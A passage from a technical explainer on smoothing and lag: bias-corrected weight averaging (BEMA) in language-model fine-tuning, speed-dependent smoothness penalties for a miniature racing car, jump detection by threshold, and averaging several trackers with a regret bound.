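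The correction depends on the curvature. If the engineer in the example assumes half the true curvature, the estimate is 16.5 instead of 10. Measuring the full curvature of a language model is impractical, so BEMA takes an ordinary running average and adds a fraction of the weights' total movement from their starting values. This means it has to store the starting weights as well as the average. The fraction shrinks over time, and with the default settings it is 25 per cent at step 1,000.

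Block and Zhang fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 930,000 examples of instructions and answers. On tests of reading comprehension, arithmetic and school subjects, BEMA reached a given accuracy earlier than the ordinary average or the uncorrected weights, and its best accuracy was higher. But performance on the reading test collapsed when they made the correction too strong. On another model, Llama3.2-1B, the latest weights without averaging did better than both averages in several tests. Block and Zhang attribute this partly to the model's trouble following the required answer format.

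BEMA removes the lag caused by starting far from the best value, but not the lag caused by drift. If the best value moves during training, the sum above gives its average position over the run. Under steady drift, that is where the best value was halfway through the run.

Block and Zhang also tested a correction that does remove the lag under drift. It doubles the running average and subtracts a running average of that average. The first average trails by $rv$ and the second by $2rv$, so the lags cancel. With $r=9$, the corrected average has 2.4 times the noise variance of the single average. In the language-model tests, it improved on the ordinary average but took longer than BEMA to reach the same accuracy.

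### Changing the penalty with the situation

All the linear remedies overshoot after a jump. A rule that changes its own smoothing weight can avoid this by smoothing heavily when the target is stable and moving quickly after a change, but recognising the change is difficult.

In *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car*, Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a small camera-guided car with the two CAPS smoothness terms and varied their weight with the car's speed and reward. They scaled speed and reward to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplied both terms by the square root of speed times reward. With full reward, the terms keep their full weight at full speed and 32 per cent of it at a tenth of full speed, as in a sharp bend.

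| Training | Completed laps, simulation | Lap time, simulation | Steering roughness | Completed laps, real track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothness terms | 59% | 18.1 s | 0.070 | 7 of 15 |
| Constant weight | 87% | 13.3 s | 0.059 | 9 of 15 |
| Varying weight | 95% | 13.1 s | 0.058 | 11 of 15 |

Cao and colleagues observed that the car with the constant weight didn't brake and steer sharply enough in tight bends, and the varying weight mostly fixed this without making the steering rougher. The evidence is limited, since each simulation figure comes from 100 runs of a single trained model and the difference on the real track amounts to two runs. The method also needs a signal for when to act sharply. Low speed works as that signal on a race track but might not elsewhere.

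A more general approach is to detect jumps from the gap between each reading and the agent's estimate. For example, the agent could treat any gap above three standard deviations as a jump and move straight to the reading. For a random-walk target with steps of 0.1 degrees and noise of 1 degree, the best smoothing weight is 0.095, which gives the gap a standard deviation of 1.05 degrees.

When there are no jumps, this happens by chance about once in 370 steps. Each false alarm leaves the agent about 3 degrees off, ten times its typical error. The rule also misses small jumps, and it catches a 2-degree jump on the first reading only 14 per cent of the time.

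If the agent waits for a second reading beyond the threshold on the same side, it responds one step later, but false alarms fall to about one in 270,000 steps. It still catches 87 per cent of 5-degree jumps within two steps, whereas plain smoothing needs seven steps to close half the gap. Smaller jumps would require more readings, and for small enough jumps the agent would wait as long as the smoother does.

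An agent that doesn't know which smoothing weight is best can run several trackers side by side, each with a different weight. Khodadadian uses step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which means 11 trackers for 1,000 steps. The agent's output is an average of theirs in which trackers with smaller past errors count more. To score the trackers fairly, the method needs an extra reading of the target at every step. These readings must be right on average and stay within known limits.

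If the target and these readings stay within $B$ of a known point, the total expected squared error exceeds that of the best single tracker by at most $8B^2\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of trackers. With $B=10$ degrees and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 1,900, while the best tracker's total error for the random walk above is about 105. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for long runs, such as a million steps in the same range, where the bound is only 0.002 per step.

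The weights also shift slowly. In this example, the least-smoothed tracker's weight takes nearly 900 steps to fall by a factor of 2.7 relative to the best tracker's. The bound compares the method with the best constant step size, so it does not guarantee that the method will switch quickly after a jump. Khodadadian did not test any of this in experiments. He notes that the agent could smooth the additional readings directly, and that earlier forecasting methods adapt to unknown movement without those readings.

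### When nothing announces the jump

If the target jumps without warning while the agent is on target, none of these remedies can help until the first reading that shows the jump. The agent then has to choose between a large movement and a period of error. For a 10-degree jump with $m=1$ and $\lambda=9$, if the target then stays still, no rule can achieve a total cost below the planning agent's 127.

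A designer can trade lag against smoothness. To be within 1 degree of the target after three steps, the agent has to cover 9 degrees. Even if it does so in equal moves of 3 degrees, the change penalty comes to 121.5, compared with a total of 24 for the myopic agent, which approaches the target much more slowly.
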